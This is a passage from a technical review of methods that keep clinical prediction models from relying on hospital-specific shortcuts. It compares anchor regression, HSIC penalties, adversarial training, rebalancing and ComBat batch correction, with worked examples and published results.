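
The best γ roughly doubled that number for boosted trees in MIMIC-III and for the linear model in eICU, SICdb and Zigong. The eICU result is striking because the gain had looked small as a percentage.

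The 3% reduction at the children's hospital was the largest in the study, but a model trained on data from fewer than 100 local patients could match even the penalised models. A general model for adults was of little use there, with or without the penalty.

The team concludes that the penalty helps most in the databases least like the training data. The children's hospital fits this pattern well when improvement is measured in percentages, but not in equivalent patients, because its improvement by that measure was relatively small.

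The theory of anchor regression predicts the largest errors in the databases with the largest shifts, but it assumes that patients are equally hard to predict everywhere. In these data, the error varied far more between databases than between values of γ, so a high error could mean only that a hospital's patients are hard to predict.

### Choosing γ

Leave-one-site-out validation on the six core databases usually selected a γ between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the three more unusual databases. Choosing the γ with the lowest worst-case error instead of the lowest average error would fit the theory better, but the hospital with the least predictable patients could then determine the choice, even if its data had hardly shifted.

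Another option is to choose γ from prior knowledge of how different the new hospital is, but in the linear models the best γ also depended on a conventional penalty on large weights. When the team made that penalty ten times stronger, the best γ became about ten times smaller, and the team knows of no explanation for this. Because of this dependence, γ can't simply be interpreted as the theorem suggests, with a value of 4 protecting against shifts twice as large as those in training.

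The boosted trees did not show this pattern clearly. At a given tree depth, the curves had a similar shape with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 trees, which suggests that the anchor penalty mainly affects the early trees.

### Anchors that break the assumptions

Nothing else in the data should affect an anchor, a condition that the name of the database meets reasonably well. For comparison, Londschien and colleagues also tried three other anchors:

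- the database combined with the ward, the year and the types of admission and insurance
- the patient's diagnosis codes
- the patient's identity number

Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on what happened to the patient, which clearly violates the assumption. Even so, every anchor could reduce the linear model's error in predicting lactate in SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. Boosted trees gave similar but noisier results.

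The team takes this as a sign that the method tolerates some violations, which would be useful to hospitals that have no ideal anchor. But the result also makes it less clear why the penalty works. Each patient contributes many predictions, so with identity numbers as the anchor, the penalty adds up each patient's squared mean residual, weighted by the number of predictions. This sum splits into two parts:

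Σₚ nₚ r̄ₚ² = Σₑ nₑ r̄ₑ² + Σₚ nₚ (r̄ₚ − r̄ₑ)²

where p runs over patients and e over databases, and r̄ₑ in the last term belongs to the patient's own database. The first part on the right is the usual penalty on differences between databases. The second penalises persistent errors for individual patients within a database, which have nothing to do with differences between databases. An improvement with this anchor could come from either part.

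### Whether the penalty removed a shortcut

The study measures how well models transfer to new databases, but does not test whether the ordinary models relied on recognising the database or whether the penalty prevented this.

The data did contain such a shortcut. The source database alone predicts circulatory failure with an AUC of about 0.67 and kidney injury with an AUC of about 0.59, calculated from the outcome rates and numbers of predictions in the six core databases. The inputs probably reveal the database to some extent, because hospitals differ in which measurements they record and how often.

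Under these conditions, the anchor penalty may favour a model that recognises the database, as it does in the two-hospital example. It may also make the model rely less on measurements that hospitals take or record differently. The reported gains are the net result of both effects, and the study cannot separate them. The study also has no known artifact that the team could remove or reverse to see whether predictions change.

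Some of the differences between databases also come from the labels. NWICU, PICdb and Zigong contain few records of urine output, and PICdb and Zigong also contain few of blood pressure. The team therefore used looser rules in these databases to decide that a patient did not have kidney injury or circulatory failure. The creatinine and lactate results avoid this problem because their outcomes are laboratory values.

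### How many local patients make outside data unnecessary

Londschien and colleagues describe performance in new databases as rather poor and recommend adapting the model with local patients where possible. For boosted trees, their method keeps the questions each tree asks and changes only the values in its leaves:

new value = d × old value + (1 − d) × value fitted to local patients

If a leaf's old value is 0.5 and the estimate from local patients is 0.2, then d = 0.6 gives a new value of 0.38. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value. For linear models, the team adds a penalty that keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The team chooses γ and the strength of the adjustment by cross-validation on the local patients.

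The team compared the unchanged outside model, the adapted model and a model trained only on local patients. Which one performs best depends on the number of local patients:

1. With very few, the unchanged outside model is best, because the local sample is too small to improve it.
2. With more, adapting the outside model is best.
3. With very many, a purely local model is best, and the outside data no longer help.

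For eICU, HiRID, AUMCdb and the two MIMIC databases, the unchanged outside model was about as good as a model trained on 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. The outside data stopped helping once there were around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. In SICdb and the three databases kept out of training, fewer local patients were enough to match the outside model. In the children's hospital, about 100 were enough for predicting lactate or creatinine.

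The upper figures are uncertain because the team extrapolated its curves beyond the patients available, and only eICU has more than 50,000 training patients for any task. The values for the two MIMIC databases may also be too high for a new hospital, because the outside data included patients from the same hospital.

These results support local adaptation more clearly than they support the penalty. Cross-validation could choose γ = 1, which switches the penalty off, and the comparison did not include an adapted model that had never used the penalty. The results therefore don't show how much the penalty contributed once local patients were available.

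### Smaller tests of anchor regression

In a much smaller test on intensive care data, anchor regression did no better than ordinary least squares fitted to pooled data from all the training regions. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, predicted patients' average heart rate on the third day of intensive care from 31 measurements and characteristics. They trained on 784 records from four US regions in eICU and tested on 67 from MIMIC-III, whose hospital is not part of eICU.

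The team's own method, DRIG, did better. It minimises

L₀ + γ × Σₑ wₑ (Lₑ − L₀)

where Lₑ is the mean squared error in group e, L₀ the error in a reference group and the weights wₑ add up to 1. With γ = 1, this is ordinary pooled least squares. A larger γ gives more weight to groups in which the model has larger errors than in the reference group. Because it compares squared errors, DRIG responds to differences in the spread of the residuals, which the anchor penalty ignores.

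The test set had only 67 records, so this ranking of the methods is weak evidence. DRIG also assumes an undisturbed reference group, which the four regions did not include.

Anchor regression and DRIG both did better in a laboratory dataset, where the task was to predict the activity of one gene in human cells from that of nine others. The training data contained 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten groups in which researchers had altered one of the ten genes. In the test groups, they had altered a gene outside these ten. Anchor regression had a lower worst-case error than ordinary least squares, and DRIG's was lower still. Results varied little for γ above about 5.

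However, Shen and colleagues picked the 50 test groups, out of several hundred, in which least squares fitted to the undisturbed cells performed worst. This choice guarantees large shifts but also favours any alternative to least squares. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) reports competitive results for a related nonlinear method on the same cells, and the results again changed little once γ passed a moderate value. Predicting outcomes in cells with deliberately altered genes is also a different problem from predicting them in data from a new laboratory or sequencing platform.

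In the original anchor regression paper, Rothenhäusler and colleagues ranked associations between the activity of genes in one human tissue and checked how many of the strongest also appeared in another. More of them did with anchor regression than with the lasso, a standard regression that sets many weights to zero. This tests whether associations replicate, not whether a model predicts well for new patients.

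The team could not use tissue as the anchor because the data were already normalised so that every gene averaged zero in each tissue. The same problem can arise with molecular tests. If a laboratory has centred every gene within each batch, a linear model's average prediction is the same in all batches, whatever weights it gives the genes. A penalty on each batch's mean residual then does not affect those weights.

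### HSIC on microscope images

Greenfeld and Shalit carried out the test of an HSIC loss that comes closest to a change of laboratory. They used a public collection of mouse cell images in which a network has to recognise which of seven fluorescent proteins stains the cell. The network learned from 41,456 images. The test images came from increasingly different conditions, up to a different day and microscope. Some results used test-time augmentation, which averages the predictions for five crops of each image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with every protein counting equally:

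| Test images | Ordinary training | HSIC | Ordinary, augmented | HSIC, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training data | 98.4 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Same plates, different wells | 98.1 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| Different plates and days | 91.7 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Different day and microscope | 93.8 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 95.4 |

On the new microscope, HSIC reduced the error rate by about a quarter, from 6.2% to 4.7%. But it also halved the error rate on held-out images from the training conditions, from 1.6% to 0.8%, so part of its advantage is unrelated to the change of microscope. With ordinary training, accuracy was 4.6 points lower on the new microscope than on the held-out images, compared with 3.9 points lower with HSIC. When augmentation was added, these gaps were 4.2 and 3.8 points. Greenfeld and Shalit report a single value for each method, so it is unclear how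 much the results would vary with retraining.

The kernel raises another question about how HSIC achieved the gain. Greenfeld and Shalit used a width of 22 for handwritten digits but a width of 1 for the cell images, which contain more pixels. If two cell images typically lie much further apart than 1, each image resembles only itself in the table K. For a batch of m images, the loss then becomes

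HSIC ≈ m × (1 − average similarity of residuals) / (m − 1)²

which no longer depends on the images. Minimising it makes all the residuals in a batch alike. This may be a good way to train a classifier, but it does not specifically prevent errors from depending on the input.

The test also had no planted link between the batch and the protein, so it doesn't show whether HSIC prevents a shortcut.

A second test used bike rental data and held out one season at a time. HSIC's residuals had up to 2% lower variance than those of least squares in six of eight comparisons, and 3% to 4% higher variance in the other two.

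### HSIC-X in simulations

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested prediction under shift only with simulated data. Their model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, two hidden causes, U₁ and U₂, and an outside variable Z between 0 and 4:

X₁ = U₁ + 0.1Z + 2Z × noise (without U₁ if Z is above 3.5)

X₂ = U₂ + noise

Y = f(X₁, X₂) + U₁ + U₂

In the training data, seven out of eight values of Z are below 0.5. In the test data, Z shifts towards higher values, until almost all are just below 4. X₁ is then mostly noise and contains almost no information about U₁, while X₂ is as informative about U₂ as before.

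For a linear f and unlimited data, the expected squared errors follow from the equations:

| Model | Training data | Most extreme shift |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.28 | 4.80 |
| Causal function f | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Most accurate linear model with residuals independent of Z | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The causal function does not use the information that the inputs give about the hidden causes. The model in the last row uses the information X₂ gives about U₂, but not the information X₁ gives about U₁, which changes with Z. HSIC-X-pen is designed to find this compromise.

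With 3,000 simulated observations, HSIC-X-pen was much more stable than least squares and more accurate than the causal function for small shifts. It also outperformed anchor regression in most cases, with known types of function and with neural networks. Z barely changes the average of X₁, so the anchor penalty has little effect. In the linear case, even γ = 100 would only reduce the excess weight on X₁ from 0.227 to 0.200.

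The simulation satisfies the assumptions of the method's theorems, but the label of a new hospital would violate them. The team used only one real dataset, to study the effect of education on the earnings of 3,010 men, and did not test prediction at a new site with it.

### No clinical test of a residual HSIC penalty

Nobody appears to have published a test of a residual HSIC penalty on patients from several hospitals or measuring platforms, although a small or differently named study may exist. More recent work has applied the idea to other problems, such as *RI-Loss* (2025), which uses HSIC in a loss for forecasting time series. Invariance penalties have been tested across hospitals. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that one raised the AUC at a held-out hospital by 2.3 points over standard training.

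It is therefore unknown whether HSIC's sensitivity to the spread of residuals helps with real hospitals, or whether a penalty on averages captures most of the benefit. It is also unknown how often three problems would occur in practice: differences in disease rates leading HSIC to reward a shortcut, a narrow kernel making predicted risks too extreme, and the penalty missing a batch signature in a few genes.

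The published tests also come from a small group of researchers. Greenfeld and Shalit tested their own methods, as did Saengkyongam and colleagues. Peter Bühlmann, who co-invented anchor regression, co-authored both intensive care studies.

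## Do other training methods against shortcuts do better?

Other training methods change the model's internal features, the error it minimises or the mix of patients it learns from. Researchers have tested these methods on medical data more often than they have tested residual HSIC penalties. Rebalancing the training data so that the disease is equally common at every site is one of the simplest methods and one of the most effective against a known shortcut. But there is little evidence that any of these methods beats ordinary training at hospitals outside the training data.

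### Hiding the site from the model

Adversarial training sets two parts of a model against each other. An encoder turns the patient's data into internal features, one classifier predicts the disease from them, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the site. Müller and Berens write the encoder's objective as

disease loss − λ × site loss

where λ sets the strength. Training repeats three steps:

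1. The adversary learns to recognise the site from the current features.
2. The disease classifier learns to predict the disease from the same features.
3. The encoder changes the features so that the disease loss falls and the site loss rises.

The method needs the site of every training patient but no site label at the new hospital. Its weakness is that the disease itself can be a clue to the site. In the two-hospital example, 62% of patients at A and 38% at B have a positive biomarker, so an adversary can use the biomarker to guess the hospital. The table gives both losses in bits, a scale on which a 50:50 guess costs 1:

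| Features contain | Disease loss | Site loss |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarker and signature | 0.645 | 0 |
| Biomarker | 0.881 | 0.958 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |

Of these three options, the encoder keeps the signature if λ is below about 0.25, keeps only the biomarker if λ is between 0.25 and 2.8, and discards everything if λ is above 2.8. If the disease rates were 95% and 5% instead of 80% and 20%, the useful range would shrink to between 0.68 and 1.24. The stronger the link between site and disease, the more precisely developers have to set λ, and they cannot use internal accuracy to choose it because internal accuracy is highest when the encoder keeps the shortcut.

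### Measuring dependence directly

A penalty can also measure dependence without an adversary. Müller and Berens split the features into two parts, z₁ for predicting the disease and z₂ for predicting the unwanted attribute, and add λ × D(z₁, z₂) to the prediction loss. They tried three versions of D.

*Distance correlation* works much like HSIC, but its two tables contain the distances between patients in z₁ and z₂ instead of their similarities. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero only if the two parts are independent.

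*Mutual information* is harder to calculate, so a method called MINE trains an additional network to estimate it. The network is given real pairs, in which z₁ and z₂ come from the same patient, and mismatched pairs from different patients. The better it distinguishes them, the stronger the dependence. This is slow because the additional network has to be updated as the features change. On chest X-rays, MINE took 52 minutes to converge, compared with 6 for ordinary training.

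The earlier examples used *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) for the squared discrepancies between hospitals A and B, where zero meant that both hospitals had the same distribution. Müller and Berens instead measured the MMD between z₁ and z₂, which would be zero if z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, even though the two would then be completely dependent. This may explain why MMD did poorly in their comparison, although they suspect the cause is that kernel measures are sensitive to how the features are distributed.

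### Comparing patients with the same outcome

When the disease causes the signs in an image, a penalty should compare patients with the same diagnosis. This is simple for a yes-or-no diagnosis but hard for a continuous outcome such as blood lactate, because hardly any patients in a training batch have the same value.

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, solve this problem with a penalty called CIRCE. It allows the features to differ between sites only as far as the outcomes do:

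1. Before training, use a separate group of patients to learn how the site depends on the outcome.
2. For each training patient, subtract the site expected from the outcome from the actual site.
3. In each batch, measure the kernel dependence between the model's features and this remainder, giving more weight to pairs of patients with similar outcomes.
4. Add the result, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the prediction loss.

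In the two-hospital example, with hospital A coded as 1 and B as −1, the average code is 0.6 among diseased patients and −0.6 among healthy ones. Subtracting the average for diseased patients leaves a diseased patient with a remainder of 0.4 at A and −1.6 at B. The biomarker model's predictions have a covariance of 0.048 with the hospital but exactly zero with the remainder, so the model is no longer penalised for detecting the disease. A model that uses only the signature is still penalised, because its predictions have a covariance of 0.192 with the remainder.

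With suitable kernels and unlimited data, CIRCE is zero only if features and site are independent among patients with the same outcome. It needs just one regression, done before training, whereas earlier measures repeat some of their regressions in every batch. That regression can require many patients, because its error shrinks at best with the fourth root of their number, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as many. Pogodin and colleagues mention hospitals as a possible use, but they tested CIRCE on general benchmarks and on images with a planted "cheat" variable. They report better results than with earlier methods.

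### One rule for every site

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning features for which the same prediction rule is best at every site. *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* uses a simple version that fits a linear predictor to the current features at each hospital and penalises the squared differences between the predictors' weights. This requires the site and outcome of every training patient.

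IRM can discourage a model from using a sign of local practice, such as a portable X-ray, whose link with the disease varies between hospitals. But it has the same problem as the residual penalties when disease rates differ. In the two-hospital example, the best predictor based on the biomarker has to add 1.39 to the log-odds of disease at A and subtract 1.39 at B, so the penalty is positive if the predictors include a constant. If the features also include the signature, a single rule can give the correct risks at both hospitals. This satisfies IRM, so the model keeps the shortcut.

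### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training, or Group DRO, minimises the error in whichever group of patients the model currently predicts worst. After each round it gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. The result depends heavily on how developers define the groups, as the average squared errors in the two-hospital example show:

| Model uses | Worst error, grouped by hospital | Worst error, grouped by hospital and diagnosis |
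|---|---|---|
| Biomarker | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Signature | 0.160 | 0.640 |
| Both | 0.143 | 0.524 |

If the groups are the hospitals, the model with both inputs scores better, because its shortcut works equally well at A and B. If each hospital's diseased and healthy patients form separate groups, the biomarker model scores better, because the shortcut fails for healthy patients at A and diseased patients at B, and their errors are no longer averaged with those of other patients at the same hospital.

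When these decisive groups are tiny, like the VU center's cancer cases in the platelet study, the method puts a lot of weight on a few patients, including any with a wrong diagnosis in the records.

### Rebalancing site and disease

Rebalancing removes the link between site and disease from the training data. It gives each patient the weight

P(disease status) × P(site) / P(disease status and site together)

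or draws patients from the rare combinations more often. In the two-hospital example, diseased patients at A and healthy ones at B get a weight of 0.625, and the other two groups get 2.5. All four groups then count as 500 patients. Among patients with a positive biomarker, the weighted share with the disease is 70% at both hospitals, so the signature no longer improves the prediction. Ordinary training on the weighted data selects the biomarker model.

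Weighting reduces precision. If a share p of patients at one hospital and 1 − p at an equally large one have the disease, the weighted data give only the precision of 4p(1 − p) times as many unweighted patients. With shares of 80% and 20%, 2,000 weighted patients give the precision of 1,280 unweighted ones, and with 95% and 5%, the precision of 380. If the data contain no patients with a particular combination of hospital and disease status, weighting cannot replace them. The model's predicted risks also reflect the artificial 50% disease rate, so a clinic with a different rate has to recalibrate them.

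Rebalancing also solves the problem with the adversary. In the weighted data, half the patients at each hospital have a positive biomarker, so the biomarker no longer reveals the hospital, and a penalty on site information doesn't push the model to discard it. Makar and colleagues used this idea in a method for a single yes-or-no attribute, which combines weights with an MMD penalty. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, by Zheng and Makar, extends the method to several attributes of any type by replacing MMD with a weighted HSIC between features and attributes.

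Their method also selects the attributes that need a penalty. It selects an attribute only if, after accounting for the other recorded attributes, that attribute is associated with the outcome and can be recognised in the image. In a test with bird photographs, where two of the 12 recorded attributes were real shortcuts, the method found both in all ten simulations. Running the same statistical tests on the raw images found both in only one simulation.

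A medical test was less convincing. Zheng and Makar added black patches to photographs of the retina so that 90% of the images without diabetic eye disease had one, compared with 10% of those with the disease. When they reversed this link in the test images, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.69, weighting alone 0.68, and weighting with the HSIC penalty 0.72. All three scored 0.91 or 0.92 with the original link, so most of the drop remained even with the penalty. The paper labels the uncertainties as standard errors in one place and standard deviations in another. If they are standard errors, the gain of 0.03 over ordinary training is about as large as its own standard error.

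### Müller and Berens' comparison

Müller and Berens compared rebalancing, adversarial training and the three dependence penalties on the same data. They used three tasks:

- telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with thin or thick handwriting as the shortcut
- detecting pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, in CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut
- detecting drusen, which are deposits under the retina, in retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut

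They selected the training images so that half showed the condition, half had the attribute and the two matched in 95% of cases. One test set had no link between them, and another reversed the link. The table shows the average AUC over five training runs for the two medical tasks:

| Training method | X-rays, no link | X-rays, reversed | Retina, no link | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
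| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

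Müller and Berens recommend distance correlation with rebalancing, which had the best or joint best result in all four columns and trained much faster than MINE. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone was practically as good. Its AUC on the reversed test was 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, so the combination's 0.85 is not a meaningful improvement. Rebalancing with the adversary did worse than rebalancing alone. The evidence for adding a penalty comes mainly from the retinal scans, where combining distance correlation with rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much more consistent.

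Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing because its two goals otherwise conflict. If disease and sex match in 95% of the training images, features that predict disease well and features that predict sex well cannot be independent of each other. Rebalancing removes this conflict, but this explanation doesn't account for why MINE did just as well without rebalancing.

After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still identify the attribute from the disease features in 67% of X-rays and 80% of retinal scans, compared with 50% by guessing. Adding distance correlation reduced these figures to 54% and 55%, and barely changed the AUC on the X-rays.

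How much the methods helped depended on how strongly the attribute and the label were linked in training. On the digits, no method helped much until the two matched in more than 85% of cases. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90%. On the X-rays, gains appeared with a weaker link, but adversarial training without rebalancing became less effective above 90%, which fits the shrinking useful range of λ.

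These results don't show how well the methods would work at another hospital. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, and the balanced and reversed tests changed only how often condition and attribute occurred together. A new hospital may use a scanner that produced none of the training images. The researchers also knew the shortcut in advance and had a label for it with every image. Müller and Berens point out that a model prevented from using one shortcut may switch to another.

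### When nobody recorded the shortcut

Many of these methods need a label for the unwanted attribute. The hospital's name is usually recorded, but the scanner settings or the presence of a chest drain may not be. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes two ways to handle missing labels.

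Methods such as Just Train Twice replace group labels with a first model's errors, giving the misclassified patients more weight in a second round of training. This works perfectly in the two-hospital example. At a threshold of 50%, the model with the signature classifies everyone at A as diseased and everyone at B as healthy. Its 400 errors are exactly the healthy patients at A and the diseased patients at B, so counting them four times rebalances the data. With real data, the errors will also include patients with wrong diagnoses or unusual disease.

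Boland and colleagues instead train a "teacher" network on a small set of images chosen to be free of the shortcut. A "student" network then learns from the full, biased dataset, with a penalty for differing from the teacher. The penalty applies at several intermediate layers as well as the final output, because shortcuts leave traces in those layers. On chest X-rays, skin images and synthetic brain scans, the team reports consistent improvements over ordinary training and over methods that use group labels. The student doesn't need a label for every image, but someone still has to know enough about possible shortcuts to choose clean images for the teacher.

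### Covariance, kernels and too much strength

In *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026) used a simulation of single cells to test whether a kernel penalty detects dependence that a covariance penalty misses. They trained models to predict how a donor's cells would look if they came from a different part of the gut. The models store the cell type and tissue in one part of their features and everything else, including the donor's traits, in another. A penalty keeps the two parts independent, so that changing the tissue does not change the donor's traits.

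The team simulated 240,000 cells from 150 donors and kept 20 donors out of training. In one version of the simulation, changing the tissue shifts gene activity by the same amount in all donors. In the other, changing the tissue triples each donor's deviation from the average for 150 of the 3,000 genes. This increases the variance of these genes ninefold but leaves their average activity unchanged, so the covariance between tissue and gene activity is zero.

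The kernel penalty is a normalised form of HSIC:

tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH))

It always lies between 0 and 1, so unlike the unnormalised penalty in HSIC-X-pen, it does not grow with the batch size. The table shows the median error for the new donors at three penalty strengths. Lower is better, and predicting typical cells of the target tissue while ignoring the donor would give an error of 1.

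| Effect of tissue | Penalty | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the average | Covariance | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Shifts the average | Kernel | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Shifts the average | Both | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2.02 |
| Changes the spread | Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Changes the spread | Kernel | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Changes the spread | Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

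A covariance penalty is enough when tissue shifts the average, but it fails at every strength when tissue changes the spread. The kernel penalty works in that case if it is strong enough. This matches the theoretical difference between anchor regression and HSIC.

The combined penalty has the lowest error in both versions at strength 0.5, but at strength 5 its error is about twice that of a model that ignores the donor. This happens even in the easy version, where either penalty alone works well at strength 5. The model still changes the cells when it changes the tissue, but the cells it produces no longer resemble real ones.

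The right strength also varied between datasets. On real cells from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, the combined penalty worked well at a strength of 10, 20 times the best value in the simulation. Its error was 0.41, compared with 0.96 for the covariance penalty at the same strength. Traeuble and colleagues trained each model only once and tested only one cell type in the real data. They also measured how well a model edits cells, so their results do not show that a kernel penalty improves diagnosis at a new hospital.

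### Tests outside the training hospitals

*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* makes one of the clearest claims of improved performance at a new hospital. Its method combines an adversary with the IRM penalty. The researchers trained it on records from three hospital systems and tested it on a fourth, where it raised the AUC from 0.819 to 0.842. The AUC fell to 0.831 without the adversary and to 0.834 without the IRM penalty. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the model's features in 39.7% of cases, compared with 72.1% after standard supervised training.

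These results are hard to assess. The description of the experiment does not name the hospitals or give the number of patients. It lists three tasks (predicting death in hospital, readmission and acute deterioration) but reports only one AUC per method, without confidence intervals. Only one hospital served as the test site. The baselines were standard supervised training and two kinds of pretraining. They did not include rebalancing or worst-group training, so the study cannot show that its more complicated method is necessary.

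The paper's theory also doesn't match its method. According to the paper, the objective approximately makes features independent of the hospital among patients with the same outcome. But the adversary receives no information about the outcome, so it compares all patients. If death rates differ between the hospitals, training against the adversary may also remove information that helps predict death.

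*Deep Stable Representation Learning on Electronic Health Records* (Luo, Liu and Liu, 2022) also reports large gains on patients who differ from the training data. The method uses HSIC to find patient weights that reduce the dependence between earlier diagnoses and procedures. This targets a link between two kinds of input, such as diabetes and insulin treatment, not the link between site and outcome.

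Ordinary training has often done well in direct comparisons. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, cite DomainBed, an older general benchmark, as evidence of its strength when all methods undergo the same controlled evaluation. Their own experiment provides a recent clinical comparison. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using either eICU or MIMIC-IV, and tested them on the other database. The MIMIC-IV test set had 9,922 patients from one hospital, and the eICU test set had 22,982 from 57 hospitals. The table gives average AUCs over three training runs:

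| Training method | Tested on MIMIC-IV | Tested on eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, data types combined early | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| Ordinary, data types combined late | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| V-REx | 0.804 | 0.778 |
| Worst-group training | 0.810 | 0.778 |
| CORAL | 0.805 | 0.774 |
| SWAD-style | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| Ordinary, DISCERN's network | 0.782 | 0.777 |
| DISCERN | 0.818 | 0.812 |

V-REx penalises differences in average error between groups of training data, and CORAL makes the covariances of the groups' features similar. Neither beat ordinary training with early combination in either direction. Worst-group training scored 0.002 higher on MIMIC-IV and 0.005 lower on eICU, differences too small to matter. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps, did better, although it does not target site differences.

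DISCERN, the team's own method, estimates the effect of each cohort's patient selection on the apparent evidence for disease and subtracts it. It improved on ordinary training of the same network by 0.036 and 0.035, but that network was a weak baseline. Compared with the better of the two simpler ordinary models, the gains were 0.010 and 0.020, while DISCERN's results had standard deviations of 0.018 and 0.016 across runs. Zhu and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, partly because they had looked at some of the test cohorts during development.

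Their simulations show why a sound theory may not be enough. When the team gave the method the true underlying factors and reversed the selection pattern, the correction raised the AUC for recognising the hidden disease state from 0.043 to 0.883. When a network had to learn these factors from raw measurements, the AUC was only 0.118. The correction also lowered performance where the shortcut still worked. At a simulated site where the original selection pattern was even stronger, the uncorrected model scored 0.995 and the corrected one 0.880.

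## Does correcting the data, or refitting at the new site, work better?

Developers can also leave the training method alone and either correct the measurements to make sites comparable or adjust the finished model using patients from the new hospital. Which works better depends on what differs between the sites. Correction helps when two machines measure the same biology on different scales. Local adjustment can also deal with a different disease rate and, given enough patients, a model that relies on the wrong features.

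### How ComBat works

Johnson, Rabinovic and Li published ComBat, one of the corrections tried in the platelet study, in 2007 for gene activity studies with too few samples for existing methods, as Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data* explains. Brain imaging researchers now use it too. It assumes that the value of feature g for patient j in batch i is

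Yᵢⱼg = αg + Xᵢⱼβg + γᵢg + δᵢg εᵢⱼg

where αg is the feature's overall average, Xᵢⱼβg the effect of recorded characteristics such as age, γᵢg the batch's shift, δᵢg its scale and εᵢⱼg noise. The method has four steps:

1. For each feature, estimate the overall average, the effects of the recorded characteristics and the spread. Subtract the first two from every value and divide by the spread.
2. Calculate the average and spread of these standardised values in each batch. These are the first estimates of the batch's shift and scale.
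3. Shrink each estimate towards the batch's typical value across all features.
4. Subtract the shrunken shift, divide by the shrunken scale, convert back to the original units and restore the average and the effects of the recorded characteristics.

Step 3 protects small batches, where a few unusual patients can look like a batch effect. The shrunken shift is w × (the feature's own shift) + (1 − w) × (the average shift across features), with

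w = nτ² / (nτ² + δ²)

where n is the number of patients in the batch, τ² the variance of the shifts across features and δ² the variance within the batch. Suppose a gene has a shift of 1.0 in a batch of five, the average shift across genes is 0.4, τ² is 0.2 and δ² is 1. Then w is 0.5 and the shrunken shift is 0.7. In a batch of 50 it would be 0.95, because 50 patients are better evidence about this particular gene.

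If the gene's overall average is 8 and its spread is 2, a patient in the small batch with a value of 11 has a standardised value of 1.5. Subtracting 0.7 leaves 0.8, so the corrected value is 8 + 2 × 0.8 = 9.6. *AutoComBat* gives five samples per batch as the usual minimum.

### Erased and invented differences

ComBat cannot tell a shift caused by the machine from one caused by sicker patients unless the analyst includes the disease among the recorded characteristics. Take the two hospitals where 80% and 20% of patients are diseased, and a protein that is 1 unit higher in diseased patients. Even if both machines measure it perfectly, its average is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. Subtracting each hospital's average, the simplest correction, gives:

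| Patients | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, A | 1 | 0.2 |
| Healthy, A | 0 | −0.8 |
| Diseased, B | 1 | 0.8 |
| Healthy, B | 0 | −0.2 |

The average difference between diseased and healthy patients across both hospitals shrinks from 1 to 0.64. Diseased patients at A and B, who had the same value before, now differ by 0.6, so the correction has created a batch effect. If two equally large hospitals have disease prevalences of p and 1 − p, a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the average difference remains. This fraction is 0.19 for prevalences of 95% and 5%, and zero when each diagnosis occurs at only one hospital. This shrinkage may be why ComBat lowered the internal AUC in the platelet study.

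Including the disease avoids this loss, because the correction then estimates the shift by comparing patients with the same diagnosis. But every such estimate has some error, and Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, show how that error can look like a disease effect. Suppose hospital A has five cases and one control, B has one case and five controls, and a gene is unrelated to the disease. If the correction by chance leaves the gene's values 0.6 too high for everyone at A, the average rises by 0.5 among cases and 0.1 among controls, so the gene appears 0.4 higher in cases.

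The later analysis doesn't allow for this error. Nygaard and colleagues measure the information in a comparison of a cases with b controls as

1 / (1/a + 1/b)

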